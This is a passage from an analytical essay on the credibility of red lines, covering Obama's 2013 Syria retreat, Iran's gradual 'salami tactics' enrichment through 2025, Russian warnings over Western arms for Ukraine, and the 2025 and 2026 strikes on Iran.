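In Syria, a strike could have changed Putin's estimate by much more. An American attack on Assad was a real possibility before August 2013, and the United States came within a day of one. Suppose that saving Assad was worth 20 units to Putin and that a clash with American forces over Syria would have done Russia 100 units of harm. Suppose also that he put the chance of a clash at 10% after Obama's retreat, but would have put it at 25% after an American bombing campaign. The expected harm is then 10 after the retreat and 25 after the bombing. Since saving Assad is worth 20, Putin would intervene only after the retreat.

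On this view, Putin learned only that the United States would not fight Assad, and did not have to conclude that Americans lacked resolve everywhere. The disarmament deal and Obama's promise of a short campaign had both suggested that the United States would avoid such a fight. From September 2014, American aircraft bombed Islamic State in Syria but left Assad's army alone, and Russia had a year to observe this.

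Several former American officials see a connection between the American retreat and Russia's intervention in Syria. William Tobey, who worked on nuclear security under Bush, argues in Gulf News' *Can America's credibility on Syria be restored?* that Assad turned to Russia to deal with his enemies at home once the deal had spared him an American attack. Singh is more careful and says the retreat "may have been a factor". Neither cites Russian testimony, but their argument depends less on it than the argument about Crimea does, because both events involved the same dictator, the same war and the same American reluctance.

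The retreat doesn't explain why Russia waited two years to intervene. In the first half of 2015 Assad's army lost Idlib and then Palmyra, and in July he admitted publicly that he was short of soldiers. Russian aircraft began bombing at the end of September. Obama said in a television interview the next month that Putin was sending his own troops "just to barely hold together by a thread his sole ally" (Government Executive's *Obama Discusses Syria, Russia Policy on '60 Minutes'* (2015)). World Politics Review's *Interests, Not Posturing, Drive Russia—and U.S.—Policy on Syria* (2015) takes a similar view, as its title suggests. Russia was also backing Assad before the retreat. By Parker's account, its navy had been delivering arms to him semi-covertly since the spring of 2013.

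Obama saw Russia's 2015 intervention as a sign of weakness, while his critics saw it as a sign of boldness. These views are partly compatible, because a government can be desperate to save an ally and also confident that nobody will stop it. Assad's losses gave Putin a reason to intervene, and what he had seen of American policy since 2013 made it look reasonably safe.

The effects of a strike are harder to predict, because missiles would have affected Assad's army as well as America's reputation. Heavy damage might have left Assad needing rescue sooner, and Putin might have sent forces in 2014. If the strike had brought Assad down, Putin could not have intervened to save him. A small strike of the kind Kerry described might have changed nothing. Russia would have been less involved in only some of these cases, and American credibility would have been the reason in only some of those.

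### The invasion of Ukraine, 2022

Russia's full invasion of Ukraine came eight and a half years after Obama's decision. Sharansky connects the two through Russia's seizure of Crimea, which he says began with the red line. His argument requires that the retreat made the seizure more likely, and that the seizure made the full invasion more likely. If a strike in 2013 had a 20% chance of preventing the seizure, which is generous, and Russia had a 50% chance of not invading in 2022 if Ukraine had kept Crimea, a strike would have had only a 10% chance of preventing the invasion in this way.

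The second of those steps is much stronger. McFaul told Frontline that Crimea turned out to be "pretty easy, relatively cost-free", and that Putin then "doubled down" in eastern Ukraine. Hollande later emphasised this step too. According to Espreso, a Ukrainian news site, he told a German newspaper after the invasion that the United States and a divided Europe had not been decisive enough towards Russia, and that Putin had counted on European disagreement all along. In this step, Putin would have been judging how the West would respond in Ukraine from how it had already responded there, which fits the finding in the previous section that the effects of backing down are strongest on a similar issue.

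By 2022 Putin also had newer evidence about the United States. If he was judging it by its actions in Syria, Trump's strikes on Assad's forces in 2017 and 2018 should have restored some of its credibility. Joe Biden then withdrew from Afghanistan in August 2021, and that December he said publicly that he would not send American troops to defend Ukraine. Putin therefore had little need to look back to Obama's handling of Syria to judge whether the United States would fight.

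Putin badly misjudged Ukraine. Russia sent columns towards Kyiv with far too few soldiers to hold a hostile country of about 40 million people, which makes sense only if Russian leaders expected the Ukrainian government to collapse quickly. That expectation had no obvious connection to Ghouta, and it made the invasion look low-risk whatever Washington did.

### Iran, North Korea and China

In 2014 some commentators expected the worst consequences to be in Iran. Brookings' *President Obama's Message to Assad, Putin and Khamenei* argued that Obama's "flaccid performance" must have made Putin's decision on Crimea easier, but that it would do the real damage to the talks over Iran's uranium. Yet Iran had signed the interim nuclear deal in November 2013, less than three months after the retreat, and it accepted much tighter limits in 2015. Sanctions and secret talks that began before Ghouta probably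 explain most of this, so the deals don't show that the retreat had no effect on Iran's leaders. But they do make it hard to argue that those leaders became bolder about uranium at the time. Iran did give Assad more and more help, but its Lebanese ally Hezbollah was already fighting openly for him in the spring of 2013, before the retreat.

The case for an effect on North Korea is even weaker. North Korea carried out a nuclear test in February 2013, six months before Ghouta, and did not carry out another until January 2016. A government that felt newly free to defy the United States would probably have tested sooner, although there may have been technical reasons for the delay.

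The Washington Institute repeats an argument by the scholar Walter Russell Mead, who wrote in December 2013 that Russia, China and Iran had begun to gain ground in the second half of that year. China began building artificial islands in the South China Sea around then, which seems to support his argument, but dredging on that scale must take a good deal of planning and may have been decided on earlier. China's pressure on its neighbours was also growing before Obama drew a red line in Syria. In 2012 it took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims.

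### What allies said and what they did

The effect on allies is much easier to document because they complained openly. Manuel Valls, a minister in Hollande's government in 2013, told Goldberg that the French had seen the list of targets and were "absolutely certain" that the Americans would go ahead. The crown prince of Abu Dhabi called Obama "untrustworthy" in front of American visitors. King Abdullah of Jordan said in private, "I think I believe in American power more than Obama does." Adel al-Jubeir, the Saudi ambassador in Washington, had assured his government that Obama would strike. He later told his superiors that Iran was the new great power of the Middle East and the United States was the old one.

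Some of these governments had done little to help. The Gulf monarchies did not publicly support the strike, and the Arab League would not call for one, according to The Century Foundation. France was willing to bomb alongside the United States but never seriously considered acting alone, according to Hudson Institute's *Macron Needs to Attack Syria*.

The US National Intelligence Council later concluded that "unenforced red lines in Syria" had damaged American influence in the Middle East. This claim is narrower than Hagel's "everywhere in the world", and how governments in the region behaved supports it. Parker found that Middle Eastern governments consulted Russia more, that some went back to buying its weapons, and that they had little reason to quarrel with it over Ukraine. Saudi Arabia increased its contacts with Moscow despite their differences over Syria, and was rumoured to be paying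 for Egypt's purchases of Russian arms. Obama's critics also blame the retreat for Saudi, Qatari and Turkish support that strengthened Islamist rebels.

But none of these governments broke with Washington. In September 2014 Saudi Arabia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates joined the American air campaign against Islamic State in Syria. They seem to have doubted that Obama would fight Assad for them but still trusted him to fight an enemy he took seriously.

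Israel reacted differently because it gained from the disarmament deal. Netanyahu, who rarely praised Obama, called the removal of Syria's chemical weapons "the one ray of light in a very dark region". His government stayed neutral over Ukraine in 2014, which suited its relations with Russia.

The French were angry partly because of how they had been treated. Lewis and Tertrais (2017) argue in *The Thick Red Line* that, whether or not the American policy was wise, its bungled execution harmed relations with France unnecessarily. Obama could have asked Congress before French pilots were preparing to take off. France nonetheless stayed close to the United States. Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron, had more limited aims in Syria, and in April 2018 France fired 12 of the more than 100 missiles that it, the United States and Britain launched at Assad's forces (Jerusalem Center's *Why France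 Attacked Syrian Chemical Weapons Facilities*).

Brands writes that observers in East Asia worried about whether the United States would stand up to China, but he names none of them. Japan, the ally with the most to fear from China, agreed to closer military cooperation with the United States in April 2015. It may still have trusted the Americans, or it may have been nervous and wanted a firmer commitment from them. Brands believes the retreat did real harm to American credibility, but he concedes that it is hard to say how the perceived weakness affected later decisions by allies or adversaries.

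### The Russian records

Sceptics such as al-Gharbi (2014), in *Credibility is about Outcomes, not “Resolve”*, dismissed the claim about Crimea as an empty counterfactual because nobody had offered evidence that a strike would have changed Putin's choices. Such evidence may exist in Moscow, because Russian officers and diplomats presumably estimated at various times how the United States would respond to a move on Crimea. If an estimate from early 2013 already put the chance of American military action close to zero, the retreat over Syria can't have lowered it much. If the estimate fell between the summer of 2013 and February 2014, and the officials gave Syria as a reason, Hollande would be at least partly right.

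The most useful papers on Russia's 2015 intervention in Syria would show what Russian planners expected American aircraft to do once Russia began bombing the rebels the CIA was arming. For the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, it would be enough to learn whether anyone still mentioned Obama's red line.

Putin's own recollections are unreliable. In March 2015 Russian television reported that he had ordered the annexation weeks before Crimea voted on it, although the Kremlin had previously said that he was only supporting the voters' wishes (PRI (2015)). He changed his account within a year, once he could claim credit for the annexation. Historians know a good deal about how Saddam Hussein judged the Americans because American troops captured his government's archives in 2003. Russia's archives on Crimea are closed and may not contain much about the decision to invade. Officials told The New York Times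 that the decision did not come from the country's national security council, so there may be no minutes of the meeting where it was made.

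## Iran crosses the lines in small steps, 2018 to May 2025

Iran kept to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal for a year after President Trump left it in May 2018, then began to break them one or two at a time. By May 2025 it had about nine bombs' worth of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapon-grade. It had crossed every red line Israel and the United States had drawn short of 90% enrichment or an actual weapon, and neither had bombed its nuclear plants.

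### How small steps get past a large threat

The term "salami tactics" comes from the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to cut off ever larger pieces of their own party, like slices of salami. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) defines the method as repeated faits accomplis, each limited enough to avoid major retaliation. Schelling illustrates it with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

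Suppose that launching a strike would do a state 10 units of harm, and that its rival takes five steps, each of which does the state 3 units of harm. If the state weighs the strike against the latest step alone, it never strikes, because 10 is more than 3. After five steps it has suffered 15 units of harm, and it would have accepted 10 to prevent that.

A sensible government looks ahead, but that helps only if it is fairly sure what the rival will do. At the first step, a strike that ended the whole series would prevent 3 units of harm for certain and another 12 if the rival meant to go on. If the government thinks the chance of that is q, striking is worthwhile when 3 + 12q is more than 10, so q has to be above 58%. At the second step, q has to be above 78%. From the third step onwards, a strike isn't worthwhile even if the government is certain the rival will go on, because the steps it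 could still prevent would do at most 9 units of harm in total.

Those figures assume that a strike cannot undo the earlier steps. If it can undo all of them, it becomes worthwhile at the fourth step, when the accumulated harm reaches 12. The rival therefore gains by making each step hard to reverse and making it look like the final one. These are two of the five conditions that Maass derives from a formal model of the tactic. The others are that retaliating has serious drawbacks, that taking the steps has few, and that more gains lie ahead.

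Crossing a line in small steps is harder when the line is conspicuous, because the rival cannot pass off a crossing as more of the same. The state can also punish each step in proportion. Suppose a sanction does 1 unit of harm to the state and 4 to the rival, while each step gains the rival only 3. Then even the first step isn't worth taking, and the state doesn't have to threaten war. Alternatively, the state can keep a running total of the steps and announce in advance the total at which it will act. Schelling's example of such a buildup is Cuba, where the Soviet Union strengthened its position for a long time, apparently unaware that the total would eventually provoke a response. But even when a state keeps a total, going to war over the small step that reaches the limit looks strange.

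### From 300 kilograms to 60%

On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after Trump withdrew from the deal, Iran announced that it would stop observing the deal's limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water, which is used in some reactors that make plutonium. Five days earlier, the United States had threatened sanctions on anyone who helped Iran sell or exchange its surplus uranium. According to the US Institute of Peace, this left Iran few ways to stay under the uranium limit. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) judged that neither change posed a near-term risk.

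The Trump administration responded by declaring that Iran must not shorten its breakout time of one year. Brewer and Nephew, in *The new red line on Iran will fail*, called this the administration's first real red line on the programme. It was a poor line by the standards of the opening section, because breakout time is an estimate, and no single centrifuge or kilogram of enriched uranium visibly shortens it from twelve months to eleven.

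On 1 July 2019, Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit on its stockpile of enriched uranium. It would have needed at least 1,050 kilograms for a bomb. Six days later it said it was breaking the 3.67% cap on enrichment, and it enriched uranium to about 4.5%. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* records that Iran resumed enrichment inside the mountain at Fordow that autumn and announced on 5 January 2020 that it would observe no limit on its centrifuges or their output. Iran took these steps roughly 60 days apart and tied them to demands that European governments make up for the American sanctions.

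The larger steps came in 2021. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in January. On 23 February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places a government has not declared as nuclear sites. On 14 April it began producing uranium enriched to 60% at Natanz. In June 2022 it had the IAEA's extra monitoring equipment removed, and that November it started enriching to 60% at Fordow too. These dates come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

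In January 2023 inspectors found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges at Fordow in a way it had not declared. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations", according to the Associated Press's *UN report*, and it did not seem to be stockpiling uranium enriched above 60%. Daily Maverick (2023) noted that such a spike could be accidental but was relatively large. An accident is plausible because Iran had only recently begun making 60% uranium at Fordow, but a deliberate test of the limits would have looked much the same.

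| Date | Step | Declared line at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stock above 300 kg; enrichment to 4.5% | US: breakout time must stay at a year | Warnings, more sanctions |
| November 2019 to January 2020 | Enrichment at Fordow; end of all limits on centrifuges | US: the same | Warnings from the US and Europe |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% | US and Israel: no nuclear weapon | New president seeks talks |
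| February 2021 | Inspectors lose access | The same | Stopgap monitoring arrangement |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% | The same | Talks on reviving the deal continue |
| June to November 2022 | Monitoring equipment removed; 60% at Fordow | The same | Protests; US gives up on the talks |
| January 2023 | Particles at 83.7% | US: no nuclear weapon; Israel: 90%, made public that June | Questions from inspectors, then informal US–Iranian talks |
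| December 2024 | Much faster production of 60% uranium | The same | European protests |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg of 60% uranium | US: no enrichment at all; Israel: no nuclear weapon | Talks under way since April |

In December 2024 Iran began feeding the two groups of centrifuges at Fordow with 20% uranium instead of 5%. Output of 60% uranium there rose to more than 34 kilograms a month, or about one bomb's worth every five weeks. Between February and May 2025 Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew by half, from 274.8 to 408.6 kilograms, while its stock of 20% uranium fell by more than half. The IAEA noted that no other country without nuclear weapons was producing 60% uranium.

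### How much of the work was done

Most of the work of enriching uranium is done at the low levels. The table shows how much each of Iran's steps contributes, as a share of the separative work needed to take one kilogram of uranium-235 from natural uranium to weapon-grade. The figures are for an efficient plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste.

| Enrichment level | Share of the work already done | Added since the level above |
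|---|---|---|
| 3.67% (the deal's cap) | 59% | |
| 4.5% | 65% | 6 points |
| 20% | 89% | 24 points |
| 60% | 97% | 8 points |
| 90% | 100% | 3 points |

Uranium enriched to 60% has already undergone most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. Published estimates of the share vary with what the analyst assumes about waste. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* puts it at over 90%, and Noronha at 95%. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculated that the 440.9 kilograms Iran had by June 2025 had taken about 55,330 units of separative work to produce and needed only 564 more to reach weapons grade, which puts the share at 99%.

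Goldston also estimated that one group of 175 of Iran's better centrifuges could turn uranium enriched to 60% into enough weapon-grade material for a bomb in 25 days. In May 2025 Iran was running seven such groups at Fordow. Together they would have needed less than four days, not counting the time to rearrange them.

American estimates of breakout time fell accordingly. The deal had kept it at a year or more, but Brewer and Miller put it at perhaps a month in December 2021, and a State Department official put it at a week in March 2022. In May 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency said it was "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the deal under Obama, said the year was meant to leave time for an international response. A week is too short for that and leaves time only for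 a strike planned in advance.

Breakout time, the most quoted measure of danger, had also stopped being much use for tracking Iran's progress, because it covered only the first bomb. It barely changed after 2022 because it was already close to its minimum, but Iran's stock of 60% uranium nearly tripled between May 2024 and May 2025, increasing the number of possible bombs.

Governments that cared mainly about a finished weapon had some reason to stay calm. In April 2022 the State Department thought Iran would need about a year to build a device once it decided to, not counting the time to make the material. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, said "several months" in March 2023 but didn't explain his assumptions. The Congressional Research Service says breakout time never measured Iran's capability accurately, because American officials had long thought Iran was more likely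 to use a secret plant than the ones inspectors visited.

### Why no step brought a strike

Iran announced most of its steps beforehand and said what would make it reverse them. "We had previously announced this," the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said when Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit, and he described the breach as Iran's right under the deal. A week later a foreign ministry spokesman again made demands of Europe and added, "Otherwise, we will continue" (USIP). Iran cut the inspectors' access in 2021 partly to push the United States back into the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress*. A government that bombs a country during such bargaining gives up the chance of a settlement, and the United States had also been the first to leave the agreement. Maass observes that a state using salami tactics tries to look legitimate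 and limited in its aims to help the doves in the rival's government, and Trump's withdrawal made this much easier for Iran.

The promise to reverse course lost value over time because Iran could ship its uranium abroad or dilute it, but would still know how to run better centrifuges. State Department officials said that because of that knowledge, even a full return to the deal would leave breakout time below a year. The IAEA had also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and said in 2025 that it could never restore that record. The United States and Israel went on treating Iran's early steps as bargaining chips even as those steps became harder to undo.

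Washington also had few ways left to punish a small step. Trump had ordered the "highest level" of sanctions in May 2018, when Iran was still complying with the nuclear deal. Because Iran was already under nearly every available sanction, it had little to lose by enriching from 4.5% to 20%. The next more severe response was war, which was out of proportion to any one of the steps.

It was also unclear which line to enforce. The line Netanyahu drew on the cartoon bomb in 2012 was one bomb's worth of 20% uranium, or about 230 kilograms. By August 2022 Iran had 331.9 kilograms, in addition to its 60% uranium, according to The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022). Iran probably passed the limit while Netanyahu was out of office, between June 2021 and December 2022, and nobody treated it as crossing a red line. Naftali Bennett, one of his successors, had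 already told the UN in September 2021 that Iran had crossed all red lines, and by that account there were none left to cross.

By June 2023 Israeli officials were saying publicly that Iran knew 90% enrichment would cross Israel's line. That line was conspicuous, as Schelling recommended, but it covered the smallest part of the work, about 3 of the 100 points in the table. Noronha distinguishes "horizontal" escalation, meaning more uranium at levels already reached, from "vertical" escalation to a higher level. He expected the West to complain about the first and perhaps use force over the second. Iran then accumulated hundreds of kilograms at 60%, as his distinction would suggest.

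A red line at 90% enrichment is also incomplete. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* argues that 60% uranium is good enough for a fairly compact nuclear explosive. Iran's known designs used 90%, but the institute thinks Iran could easily have adapted them for 60%.

The risk of a wider war also weighed against an Israeli strike. Until late 2024, an attack on Iran might have provoked a barrage from Hezbollah in Lebanon, whose arsenal had grown much larger since Netanyahu and Barak argued over a strike. Noronha wrote in August 2024 that Iran would struggle to retaliate effectively if Israel crippled Hezbollah first.

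### Sabotage and killings

Meanwhile, Israel attacked the programme by other means. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. According to Brookings, Israel killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's chief nuclear scientist, on 27 November. In April 2021 another explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged underground centrifuges, and in June a drone hit a workshop that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel for the attacks.

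Like the earlier sabotage, these attacks must have delayed Iran's programme, and they did not start a war. They also made a strike less urgent, because repeated attacks made the programme seem partly contained.

But the attacks may have led Iran to take some steps sooner. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required 20% enrichment and, unless sanctions ended, less access for inspectors. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% three days after the explosion of April 2021. It also had other motives. Joe Biden had just been elected and then opened talks on reviving the deal, and a larger programme gave Iran more to trade in those talks. The order of events can't show which motive mattered more.

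The evidence of provocation is weaker for Iran's step in January 2020. Iran dropped its nuclear limits on 5 January, two days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Axios' *Israel's attack on Iran mires years of Trump and Obama* presents this as a response to the killing. But Iran had been taking a step about every 60 days, and the next one was already due that week.

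### Proposals for a firmer line

In June 2021 Biden promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch". That autumn his envoy, Robert Malley, said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". Brewer and Miller thought this too vague and proposed in December 2021 that Biden commit to using force if Iran began enriching uranium to 90%.

*Of Carrots and Sticks* (2021), a post on a trade law blog that month, called the threat of force delusional and recommended economic relief that would keep some of its value even if a later president reimposed sanctions. The recommendation was a reasonable answer to Iran's main complaint, but the talks failed. By October 2022 the administration was saying it would not "waste time" on them.

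The United States tried something more modest in 2023. In May it reportedly discussed with Iran informal limits on the nuclear programme in return for access to frozen Iranian money, and in September it released $6 billion as part of a prisoner exchange. FDD, which opposes such deals, notes that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% kept growing that summer despite a reported understanding to limit it. Still, Iran had only 142.1 kilograms by May 2024. It had added about 20 kilograms in the previous three months, compared with more than six times as much in the three months to May 2025.

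In August 2024, Noronha made the fullest case for a firmer line. He wanted the United States to announce a line that was "firm but not overly precise", so that Iran could not creep up to its edge. He also wanted it to keep more exact lines in private, so that officials would notice when they were getting used to something they had once called unacceptable. To back the threat, he wanted Congress to authorise force in advance, and more American weapons and exercises with Israel.

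He acknowledged that any public red line tends to legitimise everything below it, including, in this case, enrichment to 60%. He also thought Iran might cross the line when American forces were busy elsewhere, for instance in a war over Taiwan, and would exploit any disagreement between Washington, Israel and the Europeans. Failing to enforce this line, he thought, would be worse than failing to enforce the one over Syria.

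Noronha's proposal depends on the credibility it is supposed to restore, which is its hardest problem. He accepted that the United States had a "severe credibility deficit" with Iran, and wanted it first to respond more forcefully to attacks on its troops. That would have taken time, while Iran could make the material for its first bomb in a week or two. He also suggested that officials consider how many bombs' worth of 20% and 60% uranium would be too much, though he named no figure. Such a limit would have applied to the total stockpile, which makes sense against salami tactics, and inspectors could still measure most of that stockpile. But the limit would have had to be higher than what Iran already had, so the United States would have been accepting several bombs' worth.

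### Russia's warnings over arms for Ukraine

In Ukraine, Western governments took the small steps, and Russia, which had the world's largest nuclear arsenal, issued the threats. When Vladimir Putin launched the full invasion in February 2022, he warned anyone who interfered of consequences they had never seen. The United States and its allies sent anti-tank missiles, then howitzers, and from June 2022 guided rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres. Tanks and Patriot air defences followed in 2023, along with the first long-range missiles, which Russia's foreign ministry had called a red line. F-16 fighters arrived in 2024. That September Putin said that letting Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles deep into Russia would mean that NATO was at war with Russia, but Biden allowed such strikes in November.

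Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in response to any of these steps. It loosened its published conditions for using one and fired a new type of ballistic missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Dnipro. Each additional kind of Western weapon did Russia limited harm, but a nuclear attack might have brought NATO into the war and led China and India to withdraw their support.

People still disagree about whether the warnings slowed the deliveries. Biden's critics say they did, and that Ukraine lost soldiers and territory while it waited for weapons it would get anyway. Officials in his administration also cited the need to train crews, the difficulty of maintaining American tanks and the small stocks of some missiles. The critics' best evidence is that Biden said in May 2022 he would not send rocket systems that could strike into Russia, and when he sent launchers soon afterwards, he held back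 their longest-range missiles for more than a year. It is harder to separate fear of escalation from logistics in the case of tanks and aircraft.

The slow pace may have helped keep Russia from escalating. If so, the steps succeeded partly because of the warnings and the caution they produced. Biden also ruled out from the start sending American troops to fight or shooting down Russian aircraft over Ukraine, so Russia never had to decide whether to enforce the line it cared about most.

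## Late enforcement: the wars over Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants, air defences and military leaders, and nine days later American bombers joined the attack. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% for four years without being bombed. It had not enriched to 90%, the limit Israel had named most clearly, and nobody had shown that it had decided to build a weapon. But by 2025 a strike had become far less dangerous for Israel, and President Trump's deadline for a deal had just passed.

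### How striking became cheaper

For years, Hezbollah's rockets had been one of Israel's main reasons not to attack Iran. In September 2024 Israel set off explosives hidden in the pagers of Hezbollah members, then killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and bombed its rocket stores. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire that November. The fall of Assad in December cut Iran's supply route to Hezbollah through Syria.

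Israel and Iran also attacked each other directly for the first time in 2024. Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles in April and about 180 ballistic missiles in October. Israel and its allies shot down most of them, and very few people died. On 26 October Israel hit Iran's missile factories and, according to Israeli and American officials, the last of its long-range Russian air defences. These exchanges gave Israeli planners some evidence of how badly Iran could hurt Israel, which they had been guessing at for two decades.

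In the opening section's rule, a state strikes if S, the cost of striking, is less than H + B, the harm a strike can undo plus the cost of backing down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Israeli government compares a strike in 2023 with one in June 2025:

| | 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah's response (chance × harm) | 50% × 60 = 30 | 5% × 20 = 1 |
| Iran's missiles | 15 | 12 |
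| Lost aircraft and crews | 5 | 1 |
| S | 50 | 14 |

Israel could not reach the plant inside the mountain at Fordow, so suppose it could undo only 15 units of harm alone and would lose 5 by backing down. The total of 20 is enough to make a strike worthwhile in 2025 but not in 2023. If American bombers had raised the harm undone to 35, the total would have been 40, still short of the 50 needed in 2023. On these numbers, the fall in S was enough for Israel to start the war alone, and American help made the war more effective.

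The fighting in June 2025 was consistent with a low S. Hezbollah stayed out, Israel lost no crewed aircraft, and Iran's missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. Israel also had reason to hurry, because Iran was trying to rebuild its air defences and make more missiles.

### Day 61

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks and allowing two months for a deal. The talks opened on 12 April. The United States eventually demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and Iran refused. Trump held Israel back during the talks. In late May he said he had told Netanyahu that an attack would be inappropriate while a deal was close.

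On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations for the first time since 2005. Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. The agency has not verified the plant's exact location, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, at first called the attack unilateral, but Trump soon wrote that he had given Iran 60 days and that this was day 61.

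By Trump's count, the punishment came one day after the deadline, much sooner than anything that followed the earlier red lines on North Korea or Iran. But the deadline was for signing an agreement, and Trump had not said publicly that Israel would attack when it passed. He may have found it easier to describe the threat after Israel had carried it out.

Netanyahu justified the attack differently, saying Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme that Iran halted in 2003. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iran had passed older Israeli limits, including the one on Netanyahu's cartoon bomb, but the evidence that it had decided to build a weapon was weak.

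On 19 June Trump said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the war. American bombers struck on 22 June, dropping 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs, 12 of them on Fordow. The Pentagon said it knew of no shots fired at the bombers. Israel had already attacked the air defences along their route, which made the strike less risky for the United States. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and nobody was hurt. A ceasefire began on 24 June. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead.

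### What the bombs destroyed

Trump said the enrichment plants were "completely and totally obliterated". The Pentagon's intelligence agency initially estimated that Iran's programme had been delayed by a few months, and the estimate leaked within days. In July the Pentagon said one to two years. Israel's atomic energy commission said many years, while Grossi thought Iran could be running some centrifuges again within months.

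The higher estimates have held up better for the plants themselves. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (November 2026) described every Iranian enrichment plant except the one at Isfahan as destroyed or badly damaged.

But Iran might be able to make one bomb sooner than it could rebuild Natanz. When the war began, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs. By Goldston's figures, a country that had kept the uranium and a couple of hundred good centrifuges could finish enriching enough for a first bomb in under a month, in an ordinary-looking building. It would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal and build a device, and Israel had killed more than a dozen of the scientists who might have done that work.

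Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the uranium survived or where it is. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Inspectors measured the stock every few months before the attack, but afterwards the IAEA could only repeat its old figure. In its report of 1 September 2026, the agency said it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location (EconoTimes, 2026, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*).

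The bombing therefore badly damaged the plants but also made the next strike harder to aim. In 2003, North Korea had created similar uncertainty about where to strike by loading its fuel rods onto trucks, but no American attack had come first.

### The threat over protesters

In late December 2025, a collapse in Iran's currency set off protests that grew into the largest since the 1979 revolution. On 2 January 2026, Trump wrote that if Iran violently killed peaceful protesters, the United States would come to their rescue. Iranian security forces then killed thousands of people, most of them between 8 and 10 January. Iran's government put the toll at 3,117, and the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency put it at about 7,000. Trump later gave a figure of 32,000.

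On 13 January Trump told Iranians to "take over your institutions" and said that "help is on its way". The next day he said he had heard that the killing was stopping, and he held off on attacking.

This was a deterrent threat that failed within days and went unenforced for seven weeks. Enforcing it posed some of the same difficulties as enforcing Obama's line on Syria. A strike could not undo the killings, and it was not obvious which targets to hit to protect people from men with rifles in more than 100 cities. The United States was also short of forces nearby. The aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln was still on its way to the region on 25 January, and Trump did not order a second carrier there until 13 February.

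A promise of rescue can also harm people outside the two governments. If some Iranians protested because they believed Trump's message of 2 January, they took a risk by relying on a threat he was not yet ready to carry out. Nobody has shown how many did, and most protesters had enough reasons of their own.

Trump had threatened Iran over protesters, but by the end of January his demand was about uranium and missiles. On 28 January he wrote that a "massive Armada" was on its way and threatened an attack "far worse" than the one in June unless Iran made a deal.

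### A ten-day deadline

American and Iranian negotiators began indirect talks in Oman on 6 February. Five days later Netanyahu briefed Trump for an hour in Washington. He argued that a joint attack could destroy Iran's missiles within weeks and that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. He also argued that protests would resume and bring down the government. Senior American officials were sceptical, and one intelligence assessment called the plan for regime change "farcical".

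On 20 February Trump gave Iran ten days to reach an agreement. The negotiators met again on the 26th. The next day Oman's foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, announced a breakthrough, saying that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium, to dilute what it had and to accept full inspection. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said instead that the Iranians had insisted on their right to enrich and boasted that they had enough uranium for 11 bombs. Diplomats familiar with the talks said Witkoff had misunderstood the offer. Busaidi had an interest in rescuing his own mediation, but the two sides had at least arranged to meet again on 2 March.

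Trump gave the order that afternoon. On the morning of 28 February, eight days into the ten-day period, American and Israeli aircraft and missiles struck targets across Iran, killing Khamenei and several other leaders.

### Was the 2026 war enforcement?

Trump and Netanyahu gave several reasons for the war, and each would make it the enforcement of a different line.

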